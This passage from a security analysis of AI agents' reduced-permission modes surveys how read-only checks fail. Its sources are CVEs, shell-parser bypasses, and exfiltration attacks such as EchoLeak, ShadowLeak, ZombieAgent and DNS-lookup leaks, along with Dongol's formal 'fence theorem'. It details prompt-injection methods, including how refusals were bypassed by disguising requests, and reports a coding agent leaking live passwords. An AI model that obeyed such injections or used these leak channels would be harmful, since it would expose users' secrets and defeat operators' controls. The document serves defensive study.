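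- AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) covers an incomplete list in its PostgreSQL server, which let queries change data.
- AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) concerns the same server in its default read-only mode. If the operator had connected it with a highly privileged account, a query could run operating-system commands on the database's machine.
- AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) concerns its MySQL server. Comments placed inside a query hid the forbidden pattern from the filter, while the database simply skipped them.

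AWS calls the MySQL server's read-only mode "a best-effort safeguard" and says the database user's own permissions are the effective boundary. The weakness also occurs outside SQL. A month earlier, AWS's *CVE-2026-18954* (2026) had reported that its server for DocumentDB let through processing steps that save their results to the database.

Proper parsing is better than a word list, but the maintainers of pgAdmin, a PostgreSQL administration program with a built-in AI assistant, needed several attempts to get it right. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-12045* (2026), their assistant originally had the same fault as Anthropic's reference server. The first fix used a parser to check that each query contained exactly one permitted statement. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-17351* (2026), that parser and PostgreSQL could place the end of quoted text differently, so an attacker could write a query that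 the parser treated as one harmless statement but the database executed as four.

The next candidate fix tried to set the database driver to a mode in which PostgreSQL itself parses the query and rejects multiple statements, but this had no effect under pgAdmin's default settings. The final fix changes a setting on the connection itself so that the driver has to use this mode. In a test, PostgreSQL then rejected the malicious query.

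These failures may be common. In *MCP Servers for SQL*, Vivek (2026) reports that the penetration tester Maximilian Hildebrand found ways around read-only mode in 14 SQL servers in July 2026, including the official one for MariaDB. The causes were incomplete lists, multiple statements and arguments that the server inserted directly into a query. Vivek's account deserves some caution because his company sells a hosted alternative and he misdates Datadog's case study to April 2026. He also doesn't say how many servers Hildebrand tested, so we can't calculate a failure rate from his account.

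### Read-only commands in a shell

A coding agent's shell tool has the same problem on a larger scale, since it can run any program on the machine. Claude Code runs some commands without asking the user because they normally only display or search text. In 2025 it recognised them with patterns that allowed a program by name and blocked arguments known to be dangerous. *Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways* (RyotaK, 2026) describes eight ways to make these commands run other programs without the user's approval. An attacker could have exploited these flaws, recorded together as CVE-2025-66032, through a prompt injection in a file or web page.

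Three of the eight used features that the patterns had missed. The standard program for sorting lines can compress its temporary files with any program the user chooses, including a shell. Git, the version-control program, accepts shortened option names, and Claude Code blocked the full name of a dangerous option but not its abbreviation. A text editor designed for scripts has a built-in instruction for running commands, so no forbidden option was needed.

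In two further cases, Claude Code parsed a word in the command as an option's value, but the program parsed it as the name of another program to run. The last method used the shell's variable substitution to assemble a forbidden command after the check had finished.

Anthropic fixed the flaws by replacing the list of blocked arguments with a list of allowed ones, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

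Even a list of allowed arguments can miss a harmful effect whose cause lies outside the command. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes how a code repository's configuration can make a harmless request for its status run a program. Its harness therefore checks the folder, its parents and the rest of the command before treating the request as a read. The paper also says a command should run without approval only if the harness reads every character exactly as the shell would, and lists this as an open problem in its own system. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), an agent proposes the same clean-up command in two projects. The command deletes temporary build files in one and the source code in the other, because each project defines what cleaning up means.

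*ParseGap* (Li, 2026) reports the most systematic test so far. Li ran commands through the unmodified checkers of eight coding agents, not including Claude Code, and ran each command in an isolated container to see what it did. In 55 of the cases, a program normally used for inspection wrote a file or started another program because of its arguments. A second set contained ordinary commands without tricks. The table shows how the eight checkers and ShellPlan, a checker Li designed, performed with a read-only policy.

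| Checker | Disguised writes or launches allowed (of 55) | Ordinary commands that aren't read-only allowed (of 316) | Harmless reads sent to the user (of 161) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Code | 47 | 53 | 3 |
| Cline | 44 | 219 | 0 |
| Roo Code | 41 | 12 | 4 |
| Gemini CLI | 41 | 39 | 6 |
| OpenCode | 41 | 48 | 4 |
| Codex | 39 | 2 | 37 |
| Mistral Vibe | 20 | 2 | 28 |
| Continue | 9 | 18 | 18 |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 0 | 12 |

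Cline's figures for ordinary commands come from its standard check, which is looser than the policy Li set for the others. Among the others, the checkers that let fewer ordinary writes through generally asked the user about more harmless reads. Codex and Mistral Vibe stopped almost every ordinary write, so they are reasonable protection against an agent's mistakes. But Codex let through 39 of the disguised cases and Mistral Vibe let through 20, so they are much weaker against an attacker.

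### Stopping the write when it happens

All of these filters read text and predict what another program will do with it. The prediction fails if the two programs interpret the text differently, or if the effect depends on something that isn't in the text. An attacker can take as long as they like to study both programs and look for a difference.

A database role or an operating-system rule doesn't depend on this prediction. If the support agent's database account can read only the orders table, PostgreSQL checks each operation against that permission as it executes the query, no matter how the query disguised the operation. AWS recommends an account that can read only the data the agent needs as the strongest control for its PostgreSQL server. In TrendAI's simulation, an account without access to the tokens table would have prevented the theft even if the agent could still write comments.

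In Li's shell tests, Codex's checker approved 39 of the 55 disguised commands, whereas its read-only sandbox, tested separately, prevented lasting changes to files in all 55. But if a command matched a user's rule allowing a program, Codex ran the command without the sandbox, even in read-only mode. All 39 approved commands could then take effect. Li reported this and the other new flaws to the affected companies on 22 November 2026. An operator who relies on Codex's read-only mode for a demotion should therefore remove any saved rules that allow commands, at least until OpenAI has fixed the fault.

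Database permissions also have gaps. Datadog Security Labs found that an account without write access could still change the settings of a shared connection through the reference server. For instance, an attacker could set a one-millisecond time limit that would make other users' queries on that connection fail. PostgreSQL also lets a developer create functions that run with their owner's rights instead of the caller's. If the support agent can call one of these, a query that looks like a read may change a table that the agent's account can't access directly, which makes the function a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler. The operator needs to withdraw the restricted account's access to such functions as well as to tables.

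ShellPlan shows that a check on text can work much better if it also controls the execution. It translates the command into a plan, checks the plan and then starts the listed programs directly, without passing the text to a shell, so nothing interprets the command line a second time. It also needs detailed rules for each program's arguments, because an early version without them still allowed 32 of the 55 disguised commands. The rules cover 20 common utilities and assume that each one behaves as Li specified. In a benchmark with ten models, agents completed 74 of 100 harmless tasks with ShellPlan and 93 without any check, and most of the loss came from smaller models.

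Another option is to test the command first. Caper, the system in *Shall We Approve?*, runs each proposed command once in a snapshot of the agent's container and records its system calls before the agent sees any result. This would reveal that the clean-up command deletes source code. It works less well for a refund or an email, because the snapshot doesn't include the payment service or the recipient.

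The support desk can avoid most of the difficulty by not letting the model write queries. Microsoft (2026) takes this approach in its SQL MCP Server, which offers the agent only the tables, views and stored procedures that an administrator has listed, and only the operations that the agent's role permits. The support agent needs perhaps a dozen kinds of look-up, and a developer can write each as a fixed query that takes an order reference and runs under an account that can only read. The operator then knows what the tool does before the model calls it, and the account limits the damage if the developer has made a mistake. The agent can still pass on what it reads, for example through the address lookup that precedes a web request.

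### What would settle the question

The published evidence shows how read-only checks fail but not how often, because researchers look for flaws and publish the ones they find. Li counted 171 security advisories about ways to bypass shell approvals between July 2025 and October 2026, and 113 of them concerned one open-source agent, OpenClaw. The 113 reflects how much scrutiny OpenClaw received as well as the quality of its software.

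A more informative study would take a representative sample of the tools agents use, weighted by how often agents call them, and run calls labelled as reads on copies of the systems behind them. It would record every resulting change. For the supplier's label, a text filter, and a database role or operating-system rule, it would report how many of these changes each would have let through and how many harmless calls each would have blocked. Li's comparison of Codex's checker with its sandbox comes closest, but it uses commands chosen to cause trouble, and for the sandbox it counts only changes to files.

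The operator would need separate figures for mistakes and attacks. If a filter misses 1% of an agent's accidental writes and the agent attempts 20 a month, the operator can expect one to get through about every five months, and may accept that if backups exist. But an attacker who has found a query that gets past the filter can use it every time, so the 1% figure would be almost useless for estimating the risk from the suspicious ticket.

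## Whether data can leave through a read

Suppose the operator has dealt with disguised writes, so that the support agent can't change anything in the company's systems. The agent may still be able to send customer records out through a read, because reading something outside the company means sending a request to an external computer.

Loading a web page is the simplest example of a read that can leak data. The agent sends the site the full address of the page it wants, and sites commonly log these addresses, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains. An address can also include data such as a search term. If an injection makes the agent put a customer's phone number in the address, the site's owner can read the number in the log, even if the site returns an error. Because the agent has modified nothing, a filter that looks for writes would not catch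 the leak.

### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973) described this problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. A customer runs someone else's program on private data. The program needs the data to do its job, so the customer can't deny it access. Lampson called the problem of keeping the program from passing the data to its owner the confinement problem. He pointed out that a leak usually leaves no sign, whereas a program that does its job badly leaves wrong results as evidence.

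Once the support agent has read the suspicious ticket, it resembles that program, and the attacker resembles the program's owner. The attacker wrote only part of the prompt, whereas the owner in Lampson's account wrote the whole program. An operator planning for the worst still has to assume that this part of the prompt controls everything the agent does.

Some of the leaks Lampson listed are obvious. The program could save the data to a file its owner can open, or send the owner a message. Three others are less so:

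- **The bill.** The owner has to receive a copy of the customer's bill, and the program can encode data in the amounts.
- **File locks.** Some systems don't let anyone write to a file while another program is reading it. The program can open and close such a file, and its owner can tell which by trying to write to it. With three files, the two can exchange a steady stream of bits.
- **System load.** The program can alternate between heavy calculation and disk access, and another program on the same machine can detect the difference in speed.

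The file-lock example shows that reads can leak data, because the program only needs permission to read a file that its owner can write.

Lampson called routes like the bill legitimate channels. He used "covert channels" for things not intended to carry information, such as the load on the system. An attacker can use either, so an operator has to consider every outward channel, meaning any route through which an outsider can observe the agent's behaviour.

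Forbidding the program to call any other program would confine it, but Lampson considered this impractical. He instead proposed masking, in which the customer determines what goes into each channel. For example, the customer could calculate the bill from published prices. The support agent's operator can do something similar by having ordinary code build the address of the courier's page from the parcel number in the order. The model can then trigger the request but can't write anything in it.

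Masking a covert channel may require the system to slow the program down or generate pointless disk activity. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply that closing covert channels imposes an unreasonable performance penalty, while the other kinds can be closed with little overhead. For a customer who can tolerate some leakage, Lampson suggested limiting how much information a channel can carry. A bill with a fixed format, for instance, might reveal only a few bits or tens of bits.

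### An image in an answer

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let data out through an assistant that couldn't send email. Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail, files and chats. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, and Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describe how the attack worked:

1. The attacker sent an employee an email with instructions that seemed to address the employee. Microsoft's classifier for prompt injections let it through.
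2. The employee later asked Copilot an unrelated question, and Copilot retrieved the email together with internal documents. The attacker had divided the email into sections on common workplace topics, so that many different questions would retrieve it.
3. Copilot wrote an answer containing an image. The image's address included the most sensitive information in the prompt.
4. The employee's browser tried to load the image and sent the address out, without a click.

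Microsoft had two more defences that should have prevented the last two steps. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but not links written in an equivalent form. The browser loaded images only from approved domains, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetches other addresses on request, so the browser reached the attacker through Teams.

Ravia leads the group that found the flaw. The group was formerly part of Aim Security, which sold protection against such attacks. It reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in May. The flaw is not known to have been used against customers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

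Images were already a known route for leaking data. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* says that the blog's author reported the problem to OpenAI in early 2023 and found little interest. Microsoft had the same problem in Bing Chat and restricted image loading there in May 2023. EchoLeak got around a similar restriction two years later.

This matters for the support agent because read-only mode lets it draft replies for staff. If the help-desk software displays images in drafts, opening a draft may send a customer's details to the attacker before the employee decides whether to approve it. The agent doesn't need a web tool for this, since it only has to write text that another program will act on.

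### Looking up a name

Before a computer contacts a site by name, it looks up the site's numeric address through the Domain Name System (DNS). If the answer isn't cached, the lookup goes to a server run by the domain's owner. That server receives the whole name, including anything in front of the registered part. Someone who buys a domain and runs its server can receive data in the names that other computers look up, even if those computers never connect to the site.

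A DNS name can have at most 253 characters, and each part between dots can have at most 63. If the attacker's domain takes 20 characters, about 229 remain for data after allowing for dots. DNS ignores letter case, so a common encoding uses 32 distinct characters, each worth 5 bits. That gives 229 × 5 = 1,145 bits, or about 140 bytes.

One lookup can usually carry an API key, the password a program uses to identify itself to a service, or a customer's name, address and phone number. Sending a megabyte would take about 7,000 lookups, or roughly 12 minutes at ten per second. A monitor could probably spot thousands of lookups under one unfamiliar domain, but a single one looks much like any other.

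Claude Code had a flaw of this kind, recorded as CVE-2025-55284. In early 2025, it could read files in the user's project and run certain shell commands without approval, including four for testing network connections and looking up domain names. An injection in one of those files could make it read a key and leak it by looking up a domain name containing that key. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes finding the list of approved commands and asking Claude which ones an attacker could misuse, and Claude identified all four.

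The researcher reported the flaw on 26 May 2025, and Anthropic fixed it by 6 June. NVD's *CVE-2025-55284 Detail* attributes it to an overly broad list of safe commands and records a severity of 7.1. The commands worked as documented and modified no files, so even a perfect test for writes would have approved them. They were unsafe because an outsider could see the name they looked up.

Claude refused the first, direct requests to read the secret file and refused to contact domains known for security testing. It complied once the researcher disguised the request and used an ordinary domain. These refusals made the attack harder but didn't limit how much data could leave.

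A web filter may not cover name lookups either. Zenity Labs' *It's Always DNS in Claude’s Sandbox* describes a test of the environment in which Claude runs code for its users. A proxy there correctly blocked web requests to outside sites, but the sandbox looked up each site's name before the proxy made its decision, so the name left the sandbox even though the request failed. In the test, a user asked Claude to summarise a document from Google Drive. Instructions in the document made Claude save an earlier chat message to a file and put the file's contents in the name of a site.

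Zenity Labs reported this on 28 November 2025 and confirmed on 12 December that Anthropic had closed the route. When the researcher retested a few months later, the route was open again because a newer deployment had reintroduced the fault. Another researcher had already reported the recurrence to Anthropic.

On the second occasion, the researcher used DNS replies as well as lookups. The attacker's DNS server can put text in its replies, so a program inside the sandbox could request a command, run it and return the output in further lookups. To start that program, the researcher gave Claude a file in a format that can run code when opened, and Claude opened it to see what was inside. According to Anthropic, blocking outgoing lookups stops data moving in both directions, because the server can only reply to a lookup it receives. The proxy therefore has to look up names itself, and only after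 approving the destination.

### Opening a page and choosing between pages

Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack, disclosed in September 2025, that leaked data through the agent's own browsing tool. ChatGPT's deep research feature could read a user's Gmail and open web pages. Researchers at Radware, a security firm, sent an email with hidden instructions to find an employee's name and address in the inbox and include them in a page's URL. When the user asked for research on that day's emails, the agent opened the page without asking the user first.

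The agent refused the first attempts. The researchers eventually told it to encode the personal data before adding it, and presented this as a security measure. This version of the attack worked every time in repeated tests, but the researchers had spent some time improving it, so the result is weak evidence of how often a first attempt would have worked.

The request came from OpenAI's servers, so neither the company's own firewall nor the user's browser could detect it. Radware also found that ChatGPT restricted which addresses it displayed images from, but not which addresses its research agent could open. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, about seven weeks after the first report.

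After the fix, ChatGPT opened only addresses exactly as it had received them. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes the next attack, in which the attacker supplied 37 addresses, one for each letter and digit and one for a space. The agent spelled out the private data by opening these addresses in order, without changing them. BeyondMachines' *ZombieAgent attack techniques exploit ChatGPT connectors to steal data* dates OpenAI's fix for this attack to 16 December 2025.

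A choice among permitted pages conveys information in the same way as a choice among L3M's fixed answers. With 37 pages, each choice reveals up to about 5.2 bits, so a random 128-bit key would take 25 fetches. With 1,024 pages, each choice reveals 10 bits:

128 ÷ 10 = 12.8, so the agent needs 13 fetches.

An agent doing ordinary research could easily open 13 pages. Sending a megabyte this way would take 800,000 fetches, which even a generous limit on page views would prevent. Restricting the agent to fixed pages therefore protects a large customer database much better than it protects a single key.

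The calculation assumes that the attacker can see each fetch. A site's owner can easily see fetches to that site, but an attacker who owns none of the permitted sites would need access to their logs or to the network. The operator should therefore count only pages whose visits an attacker could observe.

### GitHub Copilot CLI

In October 2026, the security firm Adversa AI published an attack on GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. The researchers asked the agent to read one web page in autopilot mode, which doesn't stop for approval. According to *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* (Heaton, 2026), the page contained instructions scrambled so that safety filters couldn't read them, along with the means to unscramble them. The agent unscrambled them and treated the result as its own plan. The contents of a file meant for production passwords and keys reached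 the attacker's server 28 seconds later, and nothing on the screen showed that a file had been sent.

The result depended heavily on the model. One model carried out the attack in 50% of attempts, and two others refused. Heaton doesn't name the models. He warns that users who leave model selection on "Auto" neither choose nor see which model they get. He advises users to pick a model and not to run autopilot on material they didn't write.

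GitHub declined to treat the report as a vulnerability. It told The Register that the user chose to point the agent at untrusted content. That reasonably describes one developer opening an odd page, but it doesn't help a support desk, whose agent has to read what strangers write. GitHub's position also leaves the operator to decide what the agent can reach while reading.

The case is weaker evidence about read-only mode than ShadowLeak is, because an agent in autopilot can also run commands, and Heaton doesn't say what kind of request sent the file out. A mode without commands might have prevented this theft, unless the agent could still open any address it wrote itself.

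### Cached pages

Reading stored copies of pages, as ChatGPT does in Lockdown Mode, prevents these leaks only if the provider collects the copies independently of the agent's requests. If the system fetches a missing page when the agent first requests it, the site still receives the requested address, though from a different computer. An operator who buys a "cached" browsing tool should ask what happens when a page isn't in the cache.

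A cached copy of the courier's tracking page won't show the support agent where the parcel is now. Caching also covers only web pages, so data can still leave if the agent can run code that looks up domain names or write an image into a draft.

### OpenAI's check on links

OpenAI tried to keep live pages available while blocking addresses that might contain private data. A crawler, a program that collects web pages, records public addresses in an index without access to anyone's conversations. Before an agent opens a page automatically, the system checks whether that exact address is in the index. If it is, the address existed independently of the conversation, so it probably doesn't contain the user's data. If it isn't, the system tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning.

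The check would block the original ShadowLeak request, because a crawler is very unlikely to have found an address containing one employee's encoded details. It doesn't stop an attacker from publishing many ordinary pages, waiting for the crawler to find them, and then leaking data through which of them the agent visits. daily.dev's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a summary of the Embrace The Red post, includes this objection and two suggested improvements, which are storing copies of pages and preventing repeat visits during a session.

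Storing copies of pages would help because the site would see fewer requests. Preventing repeat visits helps much less when there are many pages. It would keep an attacker with one page per letter from spelling out a word that repeats a letter. But a chosen sequence of 13 different pages from 1,024 can still convey almost 130 bits, enough for the 128-bit key. A strict limit on the number of fetches would help more.

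The warning also works only if a person notices the danger, and the support agent would trigger it often. The page the agent needs most, a tracking page for one parcel, is unlikely to be in a public index, so the check would treat it as unverified. OpenAI says the check covers only data leaking unnoticed through a URL and doesn't make the page's contents trustworthy.

### Lists of permitted destinations

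Operators can instead list the sites an agent may contact. OpenAI gives two reasons for not relying on such a list alone. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a request that starts at a permitted site may end at an attacker's. A short list also causes frequent warnings during ordinary browsing, and people can learn to click through them.

In EchoLeak, the Teams service was on the list of permitted sites for good reasons, but it would fetch any address it was given, so permitting it in effect permitted every site. Zenity's case shows that the list also has to apply before the computer looks up a domain name.

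A list of allowed sites suits the support agent better than a general assistant, because the support agent may need only the courier's site. The operator can refuse redirects and check that the site doesn't offer a service for fetching other pages. The courier already knows the parcel number, so if ordinary code also builds the address, the model can use the address to reveal only that it made a request and perhaps when.

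### Removing images and links from answers

Some defenses remove images and links from the text an agent produces. GitHub stopped Copilot Chat from displaying images after a leak, according to Quilr (2026). A link is slower because someone has to click it, but it can carry as much data as an image. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot in which the assistant collected private mail and put it in a link, using characters the user couldn't see. Amazon dealt with a similar problem in Amazon Q for Business by no longer turning web addresses into links.

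A filter that removes links has to recognise every link format that the displaying program recognises, and Microsoft's filter in EchoLeak missed one. Displaying all the agent's output as plain text avoids this problem, although a person can still copy an address into a browser.

The text may also end up in a different program. Slack and Telegram fetch links to build page previews, so a link in an agent's message can send data out before anyone clicks it. PromptArmor's *Threat Intelligence* reports that the agent OpenClaw is exposed this way by default when people use it through Telegram. At the support desk, a staff comment that is harmless in the help-desk software could leak data if the company forwards comments to a chat channel with previews turned on.

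This defence does nothing about requests that the agent makes itself. ShadowLeak needed no image or link in the answer.

### What would settle how much can leak

These cases prove that particular routes existed, but they don't show how much data in total could leave through a product after its known flaws are fixed. An operator who assumes that the model will eventually obey an injection needs to know that amount. Success rates don't provide it, because they measure how often a model obeys.

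To find out, someone would have to list every outward channel and measure the capacity of each. For the support agent, a first version might look like this:

| Outward channel | Who can observe it | Capacity per use |
|---|---|---|
| Web page at an address the model writes | The site's owner | Up to thousands of bytes |
| Image or link in a draft | The owner of the linked site | Up to thousands of bytes |
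| Name lookup | The domain's owner | About 140 bytes |
| Choice among 1,024 permitted pages | The owner of those pages | 10 bits |
| Choice among 16 fixed replies | The customer | 4 bits |
| Minute within an hour at which a reply arrives | The customer | About 6 bits |

The last row describes a covert channel in Lampson's sense. If a hijacked agent can choose when to reply, the customer can learn something from the delay. Few support desks would worry about this while the channels in the first three rows are open, but the harness could remove most of the leak by sending replies at set times.

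Testers could check the estimates by giving the agent a random secret, writing its output themselves as if they had hijacked it, and counting how many bits of the secret an outside observer recovers. They would need to record DNS lookups as well as web traffic, and to include the programs that display the agent's answers in the test. A company can't run the whole test on an agent that another company hosts. In ShadowLeak, the request left from OpenAI's network, so only OpenAI could have measured that channel from the inside.

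Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system, so the total would only be a lower limit on how much could leak. It would also go out of date, as Anthropic's reopened lookup route shows. Still, if a provider published such a list after each major release, operators could compare two reduced modes by how much each could leak, and outside researchers could look for channels the list had missed.

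The operator also has to add up the leakage over time. A fixed reply and its timing together reveal about 10 bits per ticket, so an attacker who files 13 tickets has enough for a 128-bit key. Limiting the leakage per session doesn't prevent this if the next session exposes the same secret. The company can keep the key out of the agent's prompt, as it should anyway, or replace it before anyone could file that many tickets. It can't replace a customer's home address, so the agent should see only the customer record fields that the current ticket requires.

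## Whether permissions can be cut after exposure and later restored

The support desk operator noticed the suspicious ticket after the agent had read it. Lowering the agent's trust level then limits what it can do next, but the agent may already have used its old permissions to follow injected instructions. The operator also has to decide when to restore the agent's tools, because the attacker's text may still be in the prompt or a saved note. Both decisions depend on what the agent had read when its permissions changed.

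### Rules that depend on what a program has read

Computer scientists have designed access rules of this kind since the 1970s. In 1977, Kenneth Biba described the low-water mark policy, which gives every program and file an integrity level, a measure of how trustworthy it is. A program may read any file, but its own level then falls to the lower of the two:

new level of the program = min(program's level, file's level)

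A program may change only files at or below its own level. Suppose a support agent and the order records start at level 2, and tickets from strangers are at level 0. When the agent opens a ticket, it drops to level 0 and can no longer change an order. The drop is automatic, so nobody has to judge whether the ticket is malicious. But levels never rise, so a long-running program that reads one outside message permanently loses the ability to change important files.

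The Chinese Wall policy, which David Brewer and Michael Nash published in 1989 with financial firms in mind, restricts reading. An analyst who advises one bank shouldn't see a competitor's secrets, so the analyst may open any bank's files at first but can't open its rivals' files afterward. A second rule restricts writing, so that the analyst can't copy one client's secrets into another client's files. If the support desk treated its customers like rival banks, the agent could look up only one customer per session, and the prompt would contain at most one customer's data when a hostile ticket arrived.

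FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), tracks labels on the data an agent handles. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains the two most common kinds. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label marks it as public or secret. Data computed from several inputs takes the more restrictive label of each kind, so a summary that combines a stranger's ticket with a customer record is both untrusted and secret. A policy can then allow a refund only if the decision to issue it is based on trusted data.

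A language model mixes everything in its prompt, so one untrusted tool result would make all its later decisions untrusted. FIDES avoids this by hiding selected results from the planning model, much as a quarantined reader does. On the AgentDojo benchmark, it completed a wide range of tasks securely but was slightly less useful than unprotected agents.

### A reference agent that never obeys

Someone has to decide which data flows these systems allow. The strictest policy, noninterference, requires that nothing an attacker receives depends on the user's private data. An assistant whose job includes sending its user's free times to anyone who requests a meeting can't follow that policy.

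In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) compares an agent with an imaginary reference version of itself instead of writing a separate policy. A trusted planner turns the user's request into a fixed plan before the agent reads any untrusted content. A monitor then allows or denies each tool call and each untrusted read. The reference version has the same plan and monitor, but its model treats untrusted content only as data and never obeys it.

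The real agent is relatively secure if every leak it has is also a leak of the reference agent. More precisely, suppose two runs of the real agent receive the same attacker content, hold different secrets s₁ and s₂, and look different to the attacker. Then the reference agent must also have two runs with secrets s₁ and s₂ that receive the same content as each other and look different to the attacker.

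Suppose an injection makes the meeting assistant send out the user's calendar. The assistant still counts as secure, because the attacker could have obtained the calendar with an ordinary meeting request. If the injection also makes the assistant send a password-reset code, it does not count as secure, because no email would make the reference agent send one.

Dongol points out a weakness in the definition. Suppose the reference agent tells anyone whether a guessed PIN is correct, and an injection makes the real agent reveal the whole PIN. The real agent still passes, because an attacker could already tell any two PINs apart by guessing one of them with the reference agent. A stricter version, called uniform relative security, excludes this case, and Dongol's main theorem satisfies that version too.

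### The fence theorem

The method comes from research on processor flaws such as Spectre. To save time, a processor may execute instructions before it knows whether the program needs them, and this can leak secrets unless a barrier stops it. Dongol's equivalent for agents is a fence, which revokes every tool an injection could call, at or before the first untrusted read. The fence theorem states that an agent with a fence is relatively secure for every plan and every choice of text that the model might obey, as long as the monitor never gives the tools back. The argument has three steps:

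1. Before the first untrusted read, the model has no attacker text to obey, so the agent and the reference behave identically.
2. After that read, an injected call can only request a revoked tool. The monitor denies the call, and the attacker sees nothing.
3. The reference waits while this happens. Both then continue with the same plan and the same permissions.

Every run of the real agent therefore has a matching reference run that looks the same to the attacker. Dongol proved the theorem in the proof checker Isabelle, along with verdicts on 25 small example agents.

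The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The plan is fixed before the agent reads anything untrusted, and the model can't skip or alter its steps.
- Each injection causes a single tool call, and the agent doesn't store the result.
- The model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance, which can't depend on a secret or on the monitor's refusals.
- Every call and untrusted read passes through the monitor, and the attacker can't see refusals.
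- The attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages but has no side channel, such as their timing.
- The attacker can't write to sources that the plan trusts. A calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders doesn't qualify.

The theorem also excludes tools whose answers depend on the request, such as a search engine that the attacker runs. An ordinary support agent violates at least the first three assumptions, since it chooses each call after reading the previous result and can try something else when a call fails.

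### When the cut has to happen

Three of Dongol's example agents differ only in when the monitor cuts off sending. Each reads an email from an attacker and then a secret. If the monitor cuts off sending after both reads, an injection can make the agent send the secret before the cutoff. If it does so between the reads, the injection can't make the agent send the new secret, but it can make it send private data already in its memory. Only cutting off sending before the agent reads the email prevents every injected send.

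An operator who notices a suspicious ticket should still demote the support agent, even though the agent has already read it, because demotion blocks any calls the injection hasn't yet triggered. But the operator can't assume that the session did no harm, and should check the log for everything the agent did between opening the ticket and losing its tools.

Giving tools back too soon causes the same problem. Another of Dongol's agents repeatedly reads a private report and then an email. The monitor revokes the send tool when the agent reads an email and restores it when the agent reads the next report. On the second round, the first email is still in the model's context, so the model can obey it and send the new report to the attacker. The agent passes if the monitor restores the tool only when a fresh session begins, which Dongol calls a session fence. This agent never finishes, so the proof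 also requires that the model can't go on obeying injections forever.

### Leaks and hijacks

Even if a hijacked agent reveals no secrets, it can still do things its user never asked for. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) covers such hijacks with a second property, relative integrity. An agent has this property if anything an attacker can make it do is something the reference agent could also do, given the same trusted inputs and some attacker content.

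Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. An injection that adds a second payment to Mallory fails the test, because the reference agent pays only once. An injection that changes the payee from Bob to Mallory passes, because the attacker could have named Mallory on the invoice. The operator has to fix this weakness in the plan itself, because the plan is to pay whoever the invoice names.

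The table shows Dongol's verdicts on example agents with different monitors.

| What the monitor does | Prevents leaks | Prevents hijacks |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts off sending before the first untrusted read | Yes | Yes |
| Cuts it off between the untrusted read and the secret | No | No |
| Cuts it off after both | No | No |
| Restores tools in a fresh session | Yes | Yes |
| Restores tools while the injection is still in context | No | No |
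| Allows one message, which the plan sends before the untrusted read | Yes | Yes |
| Allows one message, which an injection can send first | No | No |
| Allows web requests only to one listed address | Yes | No |
| Lets the user approve the next use of a tool | No | No |
| Lets the user approve one exact call | Yes | Yes |

The list of allowed addresses stops an injection from attaching a secret to a web request, but the agent can still fetch the listed page when nobody asked it to. The finding that the list prevents leaks also applies only to the two injections Dongol modelled. A different injection could tell the agent to fetch the listed page only if a secret has a certain value, and an attacker who can tell whether the request happened would learn whether the secret has that value.

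Approving a tool fails because the injection can use up the approval first, and the monitor then blocks the real reply. If the user instead approves the exact message, the injection can at most send that message slightly early. The timing can still leak a little information. If the private data happens to be identical to the approved reply, the reply is sent one step sooner, and an attacker who measures the delay learns that the two match.

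### The price of a fence

In one AgentDojo task, an agent has to pay a bill that contains an injected request for a second payment to an attacker. Cutting the agent's permission to make payments once it reads the bill stops the second payment, but it also blocks the legitimate one, because the agent has to read the bill before paying it. A list of approved payees allows the legitimate payment and blocks an attacker who isn't on the list, but it doesn't stop an injection from making the agent pay an approved biller twice.

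Relative security doesn't measure this loss, because the reference agent has the same monitor and loses the same payment. A monitor that denies every call would still satisfy relative security, so an operator has to measure separately how many tasks the agent still completes.

Dongol also models a support desk where a fence would block every reply. A model checks whether a customer's email contains the right credential before the desk sends the order details. An attacker instead writes that the email has passed the check, and the model accepts it.

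This desk passes both tests. The reference agent also reveals whether a guessed credential is right, and an honest customer would receive the same reply. But the attacker can use one email for every customer, whereas no single email would get two customers' orders from the reference agent. The desk therefore fails Dongol's third property, relative robustness, which requires the same reference runs to reproduce both the leak and the agent's actions.

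Real models have made this mistake. In Tensor Trust, an online game in which players write prompts to guard accounts, one short phrase that contained no access code opened 43 accounts protected by 36 different codes. Dongol selected these accounts as examples, so they don't show how common the fault is. To fix it, the model can extract the credential from the email, and ordinary code can compare it with the correct one. Unlike a fence, this keeps the service running.

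### What a demotion leaves behind

After an operator cuts an agent's permissions, anything the agent has already read stays in its prompt, and its remaining tools may be able to pass it on. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a routine code review in which a coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file, read all of the computer's environment variables instead, and leaked live passwords. It leaked production passwords and access tokens for a human-resources system after repeatedly reading entire configuration files over ten sessions. Starting a new session clears the prompt, but that doesn't help for long if the agent can open the same file again.

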